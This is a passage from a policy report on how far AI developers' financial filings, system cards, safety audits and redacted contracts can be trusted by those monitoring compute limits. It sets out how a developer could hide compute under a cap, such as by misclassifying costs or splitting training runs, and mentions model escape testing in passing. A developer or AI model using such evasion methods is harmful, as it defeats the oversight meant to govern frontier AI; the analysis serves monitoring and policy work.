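Even a stricter rule on incidents would leave most unreleased models out of public view. California requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, and OpenAI's framework covers models used only internally "in some cases". In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying externally to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether it was already using another such model internally. A developer that trained a model above an agreed limit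 and kept it for its own research would not have to publish a card, so outsiders would have nothing to compare with its promises.

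## How far the disclosures can be believed

A company's statement deserves more trust if someone outside the company has checked it and the company would face serious consequences for getting it wrong. The documents that monitors use vary widely on both counts.

### What backs each kind of statement

The table lists the main kinds of statement that American companies make, starting with the best backed.

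| Statement | Who checks it | What a falsehood can cost | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited annual accounts | An outside auditor | Penalties and damages, and up to 20 years in prison for an executive who wilfully certifies a false report | SEC, prosecutors, investors |
| Unaudited text in a prospectus | Underwriters and lawyers; SEC staff ask questions | Damages, even for an honest mistake | SEC, prosecutors, buyers of the new shares |
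| Unaudited text in later reports | The company's lawyers; SEC staff read some of it | Penalties, and damages if the company lied or was reckless | SEC, prosecutors, investors |
| Remarks on earnings calls | Nobody outside the company | The same | The same |
| Forecasts | Nobody outside the company | Often nothing, if the company gave proper warnings | Mainly the SEC |
| Blog posts and system cards | Sometimes testers whom the developer invites | Up to $1 million per violation in California for some false safety claims, and more if the company misled investors | California's attorney general, sometimes the SEC and investors |

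People who buy newly issued shares have the strongest legal claim. If a prospectus contains a material falsehood, the company is liable even if it didn't know, and directors and underwriters have to show that they took reasonable care. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, so in theory buyers could claim up to that amount if a falsehood made the shares worthless. In most other cases, investors have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, which is much harder.

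Under a 1995 law, investors usually can't win a lawsuit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and warned specifically about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't show that the executives knew the forecast was false. The law does not protect companies from the SEC. It also does not apply to initial public offerings, so Anthropic's prospectus forecast of how much of its compute commitments it will have incurred by 2030 has less protection than the capex forecasts Microsoft gives on earnings calls. The difference is smaller in practice, because courts often excuse a prospectus forecast that comes with specific warnings.

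Informal statements can also lead to financial penalties. In 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. Investors also sued over the posts, but a jury cleared him in 2023. Suing over a false system card would be even harder, because investors would have to show that a test result had affected the share price. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the attorney general can enforce the ban.

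### What a financial auditor examines

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair in all material respects. To form it, the auditor compares a sample of payments with invoices and bank records, reads important contracts, and asks banks and customers to confirm what they owe or are owed. At an AI developer, the audit covers the compute bill, the debts and the notes on future commitments, including leases that have not yet begun.

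The auditor's opinion does not cover the number of chips. If a company owns its servers, the auditor may inspect some of them to confirm they exist, but is concerned with their dollar value. If the company rents, the auditor may have only contracts, invoices and usage records to inspect.

The auditor has some reason to care how a developer uses its chips. Developers usually report the cost of serving customers separately from research, and investors use that split to judge how profitable the product is. The auditor therefore has to test how the company divided its compute bill between the two. This is the closest a financial audit comes to separating inference from training. An accounting rule due to apply to annual reports for 2027 will require companies to show how much depreciation each expense line contains. A company that owns its chips would then publish an audited figure for depreciation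 on the equipment it uses in research.

The audit does not cover claims about models. The auditor reads the rest of the annual report for anything that contradicts the accounts, but does not verify claims such as that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code or that a model failed to escape from a test.

Audited notes can also contain a lot of judgement. One example is remaining performance obligations, the revenue a supplier expects from contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled. These are roughly the supplier's side of a developer's purchase commitments. Connor, Huffman and Zhou (2026) point out in *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* that the total depends on management's view of whether customers can pay, and that accounting rules set no fixed probability of payment for including a contract. An auditor can confirm that a contract exists but can't know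 whether the customer will be able to pay in 2030.

### The record on AI washing

A company is AI washing when it claims to use AI it doesn't have or exaggerates what its AI can do. The SEC settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. They paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024).

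Later cases involved more serious deception. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's survey of the cases, describes Kubient, an advertising company whose software was supposed to detect fake views of adverts. Kubient claimed in its offering documents that the software had prevented about 300 per cent more fraud than rival products, although according to the SEC it had analysed no actual data. The former chief executive, whom the SEC also accused of lying to auditors, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Offering documents carry the strictest liability, so the case shows that even this doesn't deter every company from making false claims.

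Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that its AI completed purchases without human help. He claimed a success rate of 93 to 97 per cent. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. They also say he restricted access to the dashboard showing the real rate and gave investors' orders priority. Saniger pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, his case was the first of this kind heading for trial rather than a settlement, so courts had barely begun to decide where exaggeration becomes fraud.

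These cases are only loosely relevant to frontier developers, because they do have working AI. None of the cases concerned a false figure for compute, and the fines would be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size. Larger penalties are possible. The truck maker Nikola paid $125 million in 2021 over false claims about its technology. Prosecutors also charged its founder, but he received a presidential pardon in 2025.

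Nate is the most useful comparison because the disputed claim was a rate of automation that investors couldn't check. Anthropic's figure for code written by Claude is also a rate of automation, and outsiders can't see the data behind it. But Anthropic put the figure in a prospectus, where even an honest error could make the company liable to investors, so the figure deserves more trust than a founder's private assurances.

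Private lawsuits are growing faster than SEC cases. Quinn Emanuel counts seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Investors filed another 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) reports that AI cases made up 13 per cent of core filings but nearly three quarters of the investor losses alleged. That second share reflects the size of the companies more than how much they lied, because a small percentage fall in the shares of a very large company produces a large alleged loss.

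Some of these suits concern the same disclosures that monitors use. Connor and colleagues describe two against Oracle from early 2026. In one, a pension fund alleges that Oracle didn't adequately warn investors how much more it planned to borrow. The other plaintiff also cites Oracle's reliance on revenue from OpenAI. Such cases can help monitors even if the investors lose, because a lawsuit that reaches the evidence stage may make internal documents public.

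### Comparing what companies say with what they do

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) covers a much wider group than the companies that have been sued. It uses data from the start of 2018 to mid-2025 on Chinese non-financial companies listed on the mainland, and gives each company one score for the risk that it is exaggerating its AI work and another for its real AI investment. When the study compared each company with itself over time, changes in the first score had almost no relation to changes in the second. Among companies that had trouble raising money, a higher exaggeration score went with less real investment.

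The link may be weak partly because a score meant to detect exaggeration ought to be a poor guide to investment. The results on share prices are more informative. Shares in the companies that exaggerated most did unusually well just after a disclosure and badly later. Long-term institutional investors tended to sell these shares, while short-term investors bought them. An executive who wanted a higher share price for a few weeks, perhaps to sell new shares, could therefore gain by exaggerating.

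Estimates of how common AI-washing is depend on how researchers define it. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that put the rate of large gaps between what companies say and what they do at 12 to 15 per cent in Chinese markets, and higher in state-subsidised sectors. A monitor can't assume the same rate at frontier developers, because most of the companies in such studies use AI rather than build it, and Chinese investors and regulators may react differently from American ones.

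### Global Crossing and circular deals

Companies can also mislead people about infrastructure without inventing anything. Global Crossing built a worldwide fibre-optic network in the late 1990s and sold other telecoms companies long-term rights to use parts of it. Some of these sales were swaps, in which Global Crossing bought similar capacity from the buyer at about the same time.

Suppose two companies each pay the other $100 million for capacity. Neither gains any cash. But each can count the $100 million it received in a measure it defines itself, such as "cash revenue", and treat the $100 million it paid as an investment, which doesn't reduce that measure. Both then appear to have sold an extra $100 million of capacity, although no outside customer has bought any.

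Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. The SEC later alleged that its filings had not adequately disclosed that the deals were "reciprocal in nature", or how much its results depended on them. The company settled a class action for $325 million. Arthur Andersen, which also audited Enron, had audited Global Crossing's accounts, but much of the misleading impression came from measures outside those accounts.

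Connor and colleagues see a similar risk in AI, but involving more companies. A chip maker invests in an AI developer, which pays a cloud company for computing. The cloud company then buys chips from the chip maker, so the chip maker's own money returns to it as revenue. The supplier financing described earlier, such as Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, can work this way.

Defenders of these deals say the deals let everyone expand at once. A lender may not finance a data centre without a tenant, and an AI developer can't promise years of rent without money, so a rich supplier can solve both problems by investing in the developer. The supplier takes a real risk, because its stake may become worthless if the developer fails. The companies have also announced most of the large investments, whereas the complaint against Global Crossing was that investors didn't know about the swaps.

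One test of the defence is whether a developer's revenue from customers could cover its computing costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and compute and infrastructure costs of $9.9 billion. Some of that revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell its models, but businesses and individuals ultimately use the models, whereas Global Crossing's swaps had no such customers.

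OpenAI looks more dependent on investors. Its revenue was about $6 billion a quarter in spring 2026, and Microsoft alone recorded $10 billion of revenue from it between July and September. Even if OpenAI's revenue had doubled by then, Microsoft would have received about 80 per cent of it, before OpenAI paid its other suppliers or its staff.

Circular deals are less of a problem for counting compute than they are for investors. A circular AI deal normally ends with new chips in a building, and those chips can train a model whoever paid for them, whereas a swap between telecoms companies adds no cable. The comparison with Global Crossing is much more worrying for forecasts, because contracts that depend on suppliers' money may never result in installed chips.

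### How a cap would reverse the incentives

Appearing to have a lot of compute currently helps developers attract customers, researchers and investors. Readers of their announcements therefore mostly have to correct for exaggeration, for example by counting only the money a company has firmly committed.

If an agreement capped compute, a developer that exceeded the cap would want to look smaller than it was, rather than larger. Its earlier honesty would be weak evidence that its new disclosures were accurate, because it previously had little to gain by hiding its chips. Methods that monitors had tested for years on companies that wanted attention could also fail on a company trying to avoid it.

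American export controls already give Chinese companies with banned chips good reason not to disclose them. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, mostly to China. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A criminal investigation uncovered the scheme, which nobody could have found in the final buyers' published accounts. It involved several thousand chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

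Hiding compute requires many more people to cooperate than exaggerating it does. A company can exaggerate with one press release, but to keep 100,000 chips entirely secret it would need false books and the silence of its engineers, chip supplier, landlord, power company and bank. Several of those companies might have to lie in their own accounts. In the Customer B case, SpaceX's revenue from an unnamed customer matched Anthropic's spending, which shows how two companies' figures can expose each other.

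A cap would also change suppliers' incentives less than developers'. Nvidia would still want to report every legal sale, and its auditor would still focus on whether it had invented any. Connor and colleagues note that auditing standards require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how companies record revenue, including fraud through secret side agreements. Under a cap, monitors should therefore give suppliers' accounts more weight than developers' statements, although suppliers rarely name their customers.

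How well this reply works depends on what the agreement limits. It is strongest when a company hides a whole data centre from its accounts. The company would have to explain where the money went, and auditors look for missing costs because leaving them out makes a company seem more profitable.

A less noticeable method is to record the correct cost in the wrong category. At $1.50 an hour, 100,000 H100e cost about $1.3 billion a year, or 3 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer recorded this as the cost of serving customers, its reported total spending would still be correct, and the error might be too small for an auditor to pursue.

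A cap on individual training runs would be even easier to evade, because the developer wouldn't need to falsify anything. In three months, the same chips could perform nearly three times the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law begins to apply. As in the earlier example of a secret run, the developer's accounts would be accurate, and its suppliers would truthfully report an ordinary sale. The reply therefore depends almost entirely on the staff for this kind of limit.

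### Paying people to report violations

Staff can keep quiet about wrongdoing for a long time. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests, and the scandal broke in 2015 because outside researchers had measured the exhaust on the road. Many employees of frontier developers also own shares in their employer, so they could lose much of their savings as well as their careers if they reported a violation.

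The SEC gives whistleblowers a financial reason to come forward. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, and in 2023 it paid one person about $279 million. But it pays only for information about breaches of securities law, and exceeding a compute limit wouldn't be one unless the company had also misled investors.

An agreement could set up its own rewards for reporting violations, paid as a share of its fines. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, so a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. The EU could fine a company with $25 billion in revenue up to $750 million, and 30 per cent of that would be $225 million. Large rewards would probably also produce some false reports, so somebody would need the power to investigate what is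 reported.

State laws on AI protect whistleblowers unevenly. Illinois prohibits developers from punishing covered employees who report violations of its law, or from using contracts to silence them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the reporting employee monthly updates, and give directors quarterly summaries. Staff can also call a hotline at the attorney general's office. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so a developer's engineers there may be less willing to speak up than colleagues in Chicago who know the same things.

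### Outside audits of safety claims

Financial auditors don't check safety claims, but two recent American initiatives would bring in other auditors to check them. They are an Illinois law and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

| | Illinois law | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an auditor | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic |
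| Timing | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with the law, and the controls meant to ensure it | Whether the company's safety controls work |
| Who receives the findings | The state, with a redacted copy for the public | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for not having an audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

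In Illinois, the auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and keep the full version for the life of the model plus five years. The auditor must understand frontier model safety, and the law requires checks for conflicts of interest. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must give auditors unredacted versions of what they publish, along with anything else reasonably necessary for the audit.

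With that access, an auditor could settle disputes that other outsiders can't. In the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have looked at which safeguards OpenAI had in place on release day and what its staff thought the rule meant at the time. An auditor would presumably also need to know which models had passed 10²⁶ operations, since the law applies to those. This would be one of the few times an outsider with legal backing examined a developer's records of training compute.

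The main weakness, as in California, is that developers write their own frameworks. A company with modest promises could get a clean report every year while building more dangerous models than a company that failed to meet stricter ones. The public may also learn little from a heavily redacted copy, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The Accord covers more of the danger but has less legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including their potential to help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Independent directors oversee the results and make sure problems get fixed. Because the controls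 apply during training, they could cover models that the company never releases. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of the month, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies only "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December commitment before any outside audit had begun.

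The Accord also doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from strict rules on who may perform them, but the criticism is right. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and Arthur Andersen's record shows what can go wrong. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but nobody yet inspects the auditors of AI safety.

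Securities law gives the Accord a little more force than its text alone. Five of the six companies have listed shares, and OpenAI raises money from private investors. The companies are free to ignore the deadlines, but one that falsely told investors an independent auditor had approved its safety controls could face the same kind of fraud case as Kubient or Nate.

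## Commercial secrecy and other grounds for withholding

A company can be truthful in everything it publishes and still leave out what a monitor most wants to know. It may do so on any of several different grounds.

| Why the fact is missing | Example | What could bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Investors would not find it material | A $300 million training run at a company with $60 billion in revenue | A law that requires the fact whatever its size |
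| It is a trade secret | The mix of data behind a model | A confidential report to a regulator, or a leak |
| It is part of a larger total | Google DeepMind's costs, inside Alphabet's | A rule requiring separate figures |
| It is not due yet | Anthropic's accounts, until October 2026 | Time |
| The state forbids disclosure | Classified tests of a model | A decision by the state |

Companies often have more than one reason for withholding a figure. The cost of a single training run may be immaterial, secret and part of a larger research budget, so changing one disclosure rule would not reveal it. Companies rarely explain an omission, so outsiders usually have to guess the reason.

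### What developers treat as trade secrets

California and federal law define a trade secret in much the same way. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date. The law forbids stealing it, but a competitor that works out the same information independently may use it.

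xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against California, sets out at length developers' case for keeping their data secret. xAI claims that the sources of its training data, the amount it uses and its methods for cleaning the data are trade secrets. As an example, it says many developers might get legal texts from the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, could train a better model, and its rivals would use that source too if they found out. xAI says it makes all employees sign confidentiality terms and limits which datasets each of them can open, and for how long.

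A similar argument applies to compute. If a developer revealed that it had matched a rival's model with a third of the compute, the rival would learn that a much more efficient method existed, though not how it worked. Disclosing the size of a training run still under way could also help competitors guess when the next model was coming.

Theft is a real danger. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software while secretly working with Chinese companies. Accusations between American rivals have been harder to prove. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff and encouraging them to take source code, but in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case for the second time. She said that asking new employees about their past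 work was not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Developers can have safety reasons for secrecy as well as commercial ones, because publishing a training method would also give it to careless developers and to governments outside an agreement. But this is a much better argument for hiding methods than for hiding total compute. DeepSeek published the chip-hours for its V3 model, Amazon its number of Trainium2 chips, and OpenAI its power use, and none of them seems to have suffered for it. Those companies chose which figures to release, so their experience doesn't prove that every figure is harmless, but it suggests that developers could report compute totals, at least for older models, without revealing much sensitive information.

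### What secrecy agreements keep out of the news

The non-disclosure agreements that protect source code can also stop employees from talking about misconduct. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, studied what happened after American states weakened such agreements where they covered misconduct. The press published more about the affected companies than about comparable ones elsewhere, particularly on legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were also more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. This is good evidence that companies had been using the agreements to keep back facts that mattered even to investors. The effect was concentrated in companies with large workforces and a lot of press coverage. Frontier developers get a lot of coverage, but some employ few people, so the finding may apply less to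 them.

OpenAI's exit agreements did more than protect secrets. Until May 2024, they included terms under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported them.

### Redacted contracts

A listed company has to file any contract on which its business substantially depends, but it can black out parts of the text. The SEC used to approve each redaction in advance. Since April 2019 companies have made the decision themselves, though SEC staff can ask to see the missing text afterwards. The new rule originally allowed a company to remove terms that were immaterial and would probably cause competitive harm if published. In 2020 the SEC replaced the second condition, so the terms must still be immaterial, but the company only has to show that it treats them as private.

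Companies often redact prices, quantities and delivery dates, which monitors need to convert money into compute. For example, a developer might file a five-year, $10 billion contract but redact the unit price and the number of chips. The contract would buy about 152,000 H100e at $1.50 per H100e-hour but 91,000 at $2.50, so the developer's capacity would be uncertain by a factor of 1.7.

*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) calls the original two conditions "inherently contradictory" because they require information to matter to competitors but not to investors. That seems too strong, since the price of a chip could help a rival negotiate with the same supplier without changing what a company the size of Microsoft is worth.

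Their results are still worrying, because share prices took longer to absorb new information and insiders traded more after companies filed redacted contracts than after they filed unredacted ones. *Redacted* (2023), an article from Yoon's university, SMU, explains that insiders should not have changed their behaviour if the missing text were unimportant, but their purchases and sales both rose immediately after the filing. Once the 2019 rule came in, companies redacted more often and the difference in insider trading grew, but there was no similar change in how quickly prices absorbed information.

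The accounting professors Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su tried to separate redactions that protect secrets from those that hide bad news, as they describe in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They measured how heavily short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were betting against each company, removed the part that ordinary factors could explain, and treated the rest as a sign of bad news that managers already knew. When this measure was high, companies asked the SEC for more redactions in the next quarter, and their profits and share prices later did worse. Companies that asked when it was low did better afterwards, which fits with redacting to protect valuable secrets.

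The professors also mention Tesla, which made almost 3,000 redactions over two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. That example is weaker evidence than their statistics, since Tesla was starting production of the Model 3 and probably had many real secrets.

Companies may also redact to gain an advantage over parties other than investors, such as rivals and unions. Tian and Yu (2018) found that companies redacted more when new rivals threatened their products, but only if the companies had more debt or less cash than those rivals. *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?* (Yoo, 2019) reports that companies redacted strategically when wage talks with unions were near. An AI developer that rents computing power from several cloud companies has a similar reason to hide what each one charges.

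None of this research was about AI, and it doesn't establish what share of redactions hides bad news. The SEC provides some check, since Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that redacting companies received more questions from SEC staff and took longer to resolve them. But the staff's job is to protect investors, so they have little reason to object if a company removes a chip count that matters only to monitors.

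### Draft prospectuses

A company preparing to sell shares can send the SEC a draft prospectus in confidence, and doesn't have to publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June 2026 and published a prospectus on 26 October, 147 days later. In its June notice, Anthropic included no accounts and said that it had not set the price or the number of shares, and that the offering would depend on market conditions.

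During those 147 days, SEC staff could read and question Anthropic's finances, while the public relied on leaks, including reports on the September draft. The delay serves a reasonable purpose by letting a company correct mistakes before investors rely on them, or abandon the offering without showing its accounts to competitors. If OpenAI withdrew its draft, the public might never see it.

Most of this secrecy is temporary. Once a company goes ahead with its offering, it has to publish its earlier drafts, which is how reporters found the sentence about the cost of Colossus II that SpaceX had deleted. The SEC also releases its correspondence with the company, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Anthropic's correspondence could be released in the second half of December 2026 at the earliest.

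### Laboratories inside larger companies

Listed companies report results by segment, meaning a part of the business that the top executive reviews separately. A company must normally publish separate figures for a segment that accounts for at least 10 per cent of the company's revenue, profit or assets. At Alphabet, 10 per cent of revenue is more than $40 billion. A research laboratory that sells little under its own name may not count as a segment. Alphabet includes much of Google DeepMind's cost in the "Alphabet-level activities" described earlier.

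Important businesses can stay hidden this way for years. Amazon reported its cloud business, AWS, under "other" until April 2015. The first separate figures showed quarterly revenue of about $1.6 billion and an operating margin of 17 per cent, which surprised many investors. Companies can also merge segments, as Microsoft did in October 2026, and break a data series that outsiders had been following.

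A subsidiary's own accounts sometimes help monitors. DeepMind's British company must file accounts in the UK, and these showed a loss of £477 million in 2019 and a profit of £44 million in 2020. But its revenue came from other Alphabet companies and more than tripled in 2020, so the change reflects how much Alphabet decided to pay DeepMind more than it reflects DeepMind's research. Monitors would learn more from its staff numbers and costs, although those leave out computing that another part of Google pays for.

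### Confidentiality in AI laws

Some AI laws explicitly allow developers to withhold information. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its safety framework and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act also permits redactions.

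The public can't use California's records law to obtain developers' incident reports or their summaries of internal risks. From 2027 the state will publish an aggregated, anonymized summary of incidents each year, which could show whether incidents are becoming more common but not which developer to watch. Confidentiality may still produce better information overall, because a company is more likely to report an embarrassing accident promptly if its rivals won't read about it.

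The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive, so the AI Office may be unable to publish the compute figures it obtains. The Act does require the European Commission to publish a list of models with "systemic risk", which normally includes those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The list is a useful compromise for monitors because it roughly indicates whether a model's training compute is above that threshold without revealing the exact amount.

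### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. The summaries must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, the number of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it includes personal information.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that California was taking its property without paying for it, forcing it to speak, and using terms too vague to follow. In the complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argued that consumers care how well a model performs and that only competitors would use the details.

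Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry in general terms without alleging that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He found that xAI's forced-speech claim had a "distinct possibility" of success, which was not enough to block the law. He also found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries.

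The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sides with California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large developers control information about systems that are becoming part of everyone's life online. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the AI policy group CAIDP, objects that xAI is claiming ownership of facts about personal data and copyrighted work that it got from other people. This is a fair complaint about the data, but a list of sources can be valuable even if each source belongs to someone else.

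According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, and developers still have to comply.

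The case matters to monitors because the amount of data is one of two numbers they need to estimate a training run. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, and developers usually keep the number of weights secret too. In practice, the summaries are too vague for this calculation, because the law accepts rough ranges and, as Popular AI notes, OpenAI's summary groups the data behind all its systems into broad sources. xAI may therefore be fighting a law that reveals very little as companies currently apply it.

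### The national-security exemption in securities law

Governments can also keep facts out of company disclosures. Section 13(b)(3) of the U.S. Securities Exchange Act, which dates from the *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*, gives companies a narrow exemption from some record-keeping duties on national-security grounds.

The exemption applies only to the duties in paragraph (2) of the same subsection, which are mainly to keep books that accurately reflect the company's transactions and to maintain internal accounting controls. It protects someone who cooperates with the head of a federal agency responsible for a national-security matter. Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, that agency head must issue a "specific, written directive" and must have the president's authority to do so. Each directive must describe the facts it covers, and it expires after a year unless the agency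 head renews it in writing. The congressional intelligence committees receive a yearly summary, but the public doesn't.

A directive does not remove the duty to file annual and quarterly reports, which a different part of *15 USC 78m* (OpenJurist) imposes. It also does not permit a company to deceive investors. But if a company lawfully left a secret data centre out of its books, accounts based on them could be incomplete, and an outsider would have no way to know about the directive.

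Two SEC rules probably matter more than directives under section 13(b)(3). They forbid companies to put classified information in a prospectus or periodic report, even if another rule would require it, so a company can omit a classified fact without a directive. It must instead file a statement from the relevant agency that the information is classified or that a decision on its classification is pending.

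### Secret rules for testing models

The American government has become more secretive about its own checks on AI. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before release (AI Law Wiki, *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026*, 2026). CAISI had been publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI to pause these reports while the government carried out a new executive order.

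President Trump had signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It calls for a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models, under non-disclosure terms, for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get a model before the public does, so this period is not necessarily the 30 days before public release that press reports often describe.

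The order rules out compulsory licensing, but developers may still wonder how free they are to refuse. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that the government used export controls that same month to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had improved the models' security.

On 4 August officials showed the draft rules for this scheme to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but said they would not publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the rules exclude open models and cover closed ones with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but do not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear who the trusted partners were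 and whether they could include foreign governments. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), some people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to.

The non-profit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the rules, participants and legal authority behind the government's AI evaluation framework, and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the process. The government soon released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed.

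On 30 October the government refused to release the rest of its records on the AI testing framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that the government withheld in full. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and internal deliberations and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but still declined to produce the key documents.

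Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried it most. Publishing the names of participating companies and the scheme's legal basis would reveal much less. Critics with very different politics have objected to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours small government, says that a "black box" violates the rule of law. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that the leaked parts don't seem to address many of the main safety concerns.

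Outsiders now often depend on developers to learn that a review took place. Google, for example, said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Outsiders can't learn from such a statement what the government found.

### If frontier work became classified

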